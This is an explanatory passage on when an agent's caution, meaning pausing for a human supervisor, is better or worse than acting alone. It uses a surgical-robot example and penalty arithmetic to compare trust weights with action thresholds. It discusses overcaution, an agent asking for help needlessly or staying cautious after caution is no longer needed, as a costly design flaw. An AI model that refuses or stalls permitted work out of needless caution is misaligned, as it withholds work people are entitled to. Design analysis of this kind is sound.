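Distrust is safer than overtrust when a mistake would be serious or irreversible, the fallback is reliable in the agent's current situation, the supervisor has time to spare, and waiting does little harm. A surgical robot that can pause while an experienced surgeon takes over may meet all these conditions. Overtrust is then much worse, because a missed pause could injure the patient, while an unnecessary one wastes a few minutes.

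The comparison can reverse if one of these conditions doesn't hold. If the surgeon is in another hospital and the patient is bleeding, stopping may be the most dangerous option. If mistakes are minor and easy to undo, an agent that keeps asking for help wastes more than it saves. For example, if the penalty is 2 for a mistake and 1 for asking for help, an agent that is right 90% of the time should act alone, with an average penalty of 0.2 per decision. If distrust makes it always ask, the penalty is 1 per decision, five times as high.

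Distrust can also be harder to unlearn than overtrust, because the agent gets no evidence that the actions it rejected would have worked. Temporary caution in a new environment is therefore easier to justify than permanent caution, provided the agent or its designer can find out when caution is no longer needed.

A designer can make an agent more cautious by lowering its trust weights or by raising the threshold for acting alone. Raising the threshold is usually better, because the weights then stay accurate when the penalties change. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of success, and the designer has lowered its weight to 0.80 for safety. With perfect help and a threshold of 0.95, the agent asks for help at either weight. If a less reliable helper takes over and the right threshold drops to 0.85, an agent with the accurate weight acts alone, for an average penalty of 2, while an agent with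 the lowered weight still asks, for a penalty of 3.
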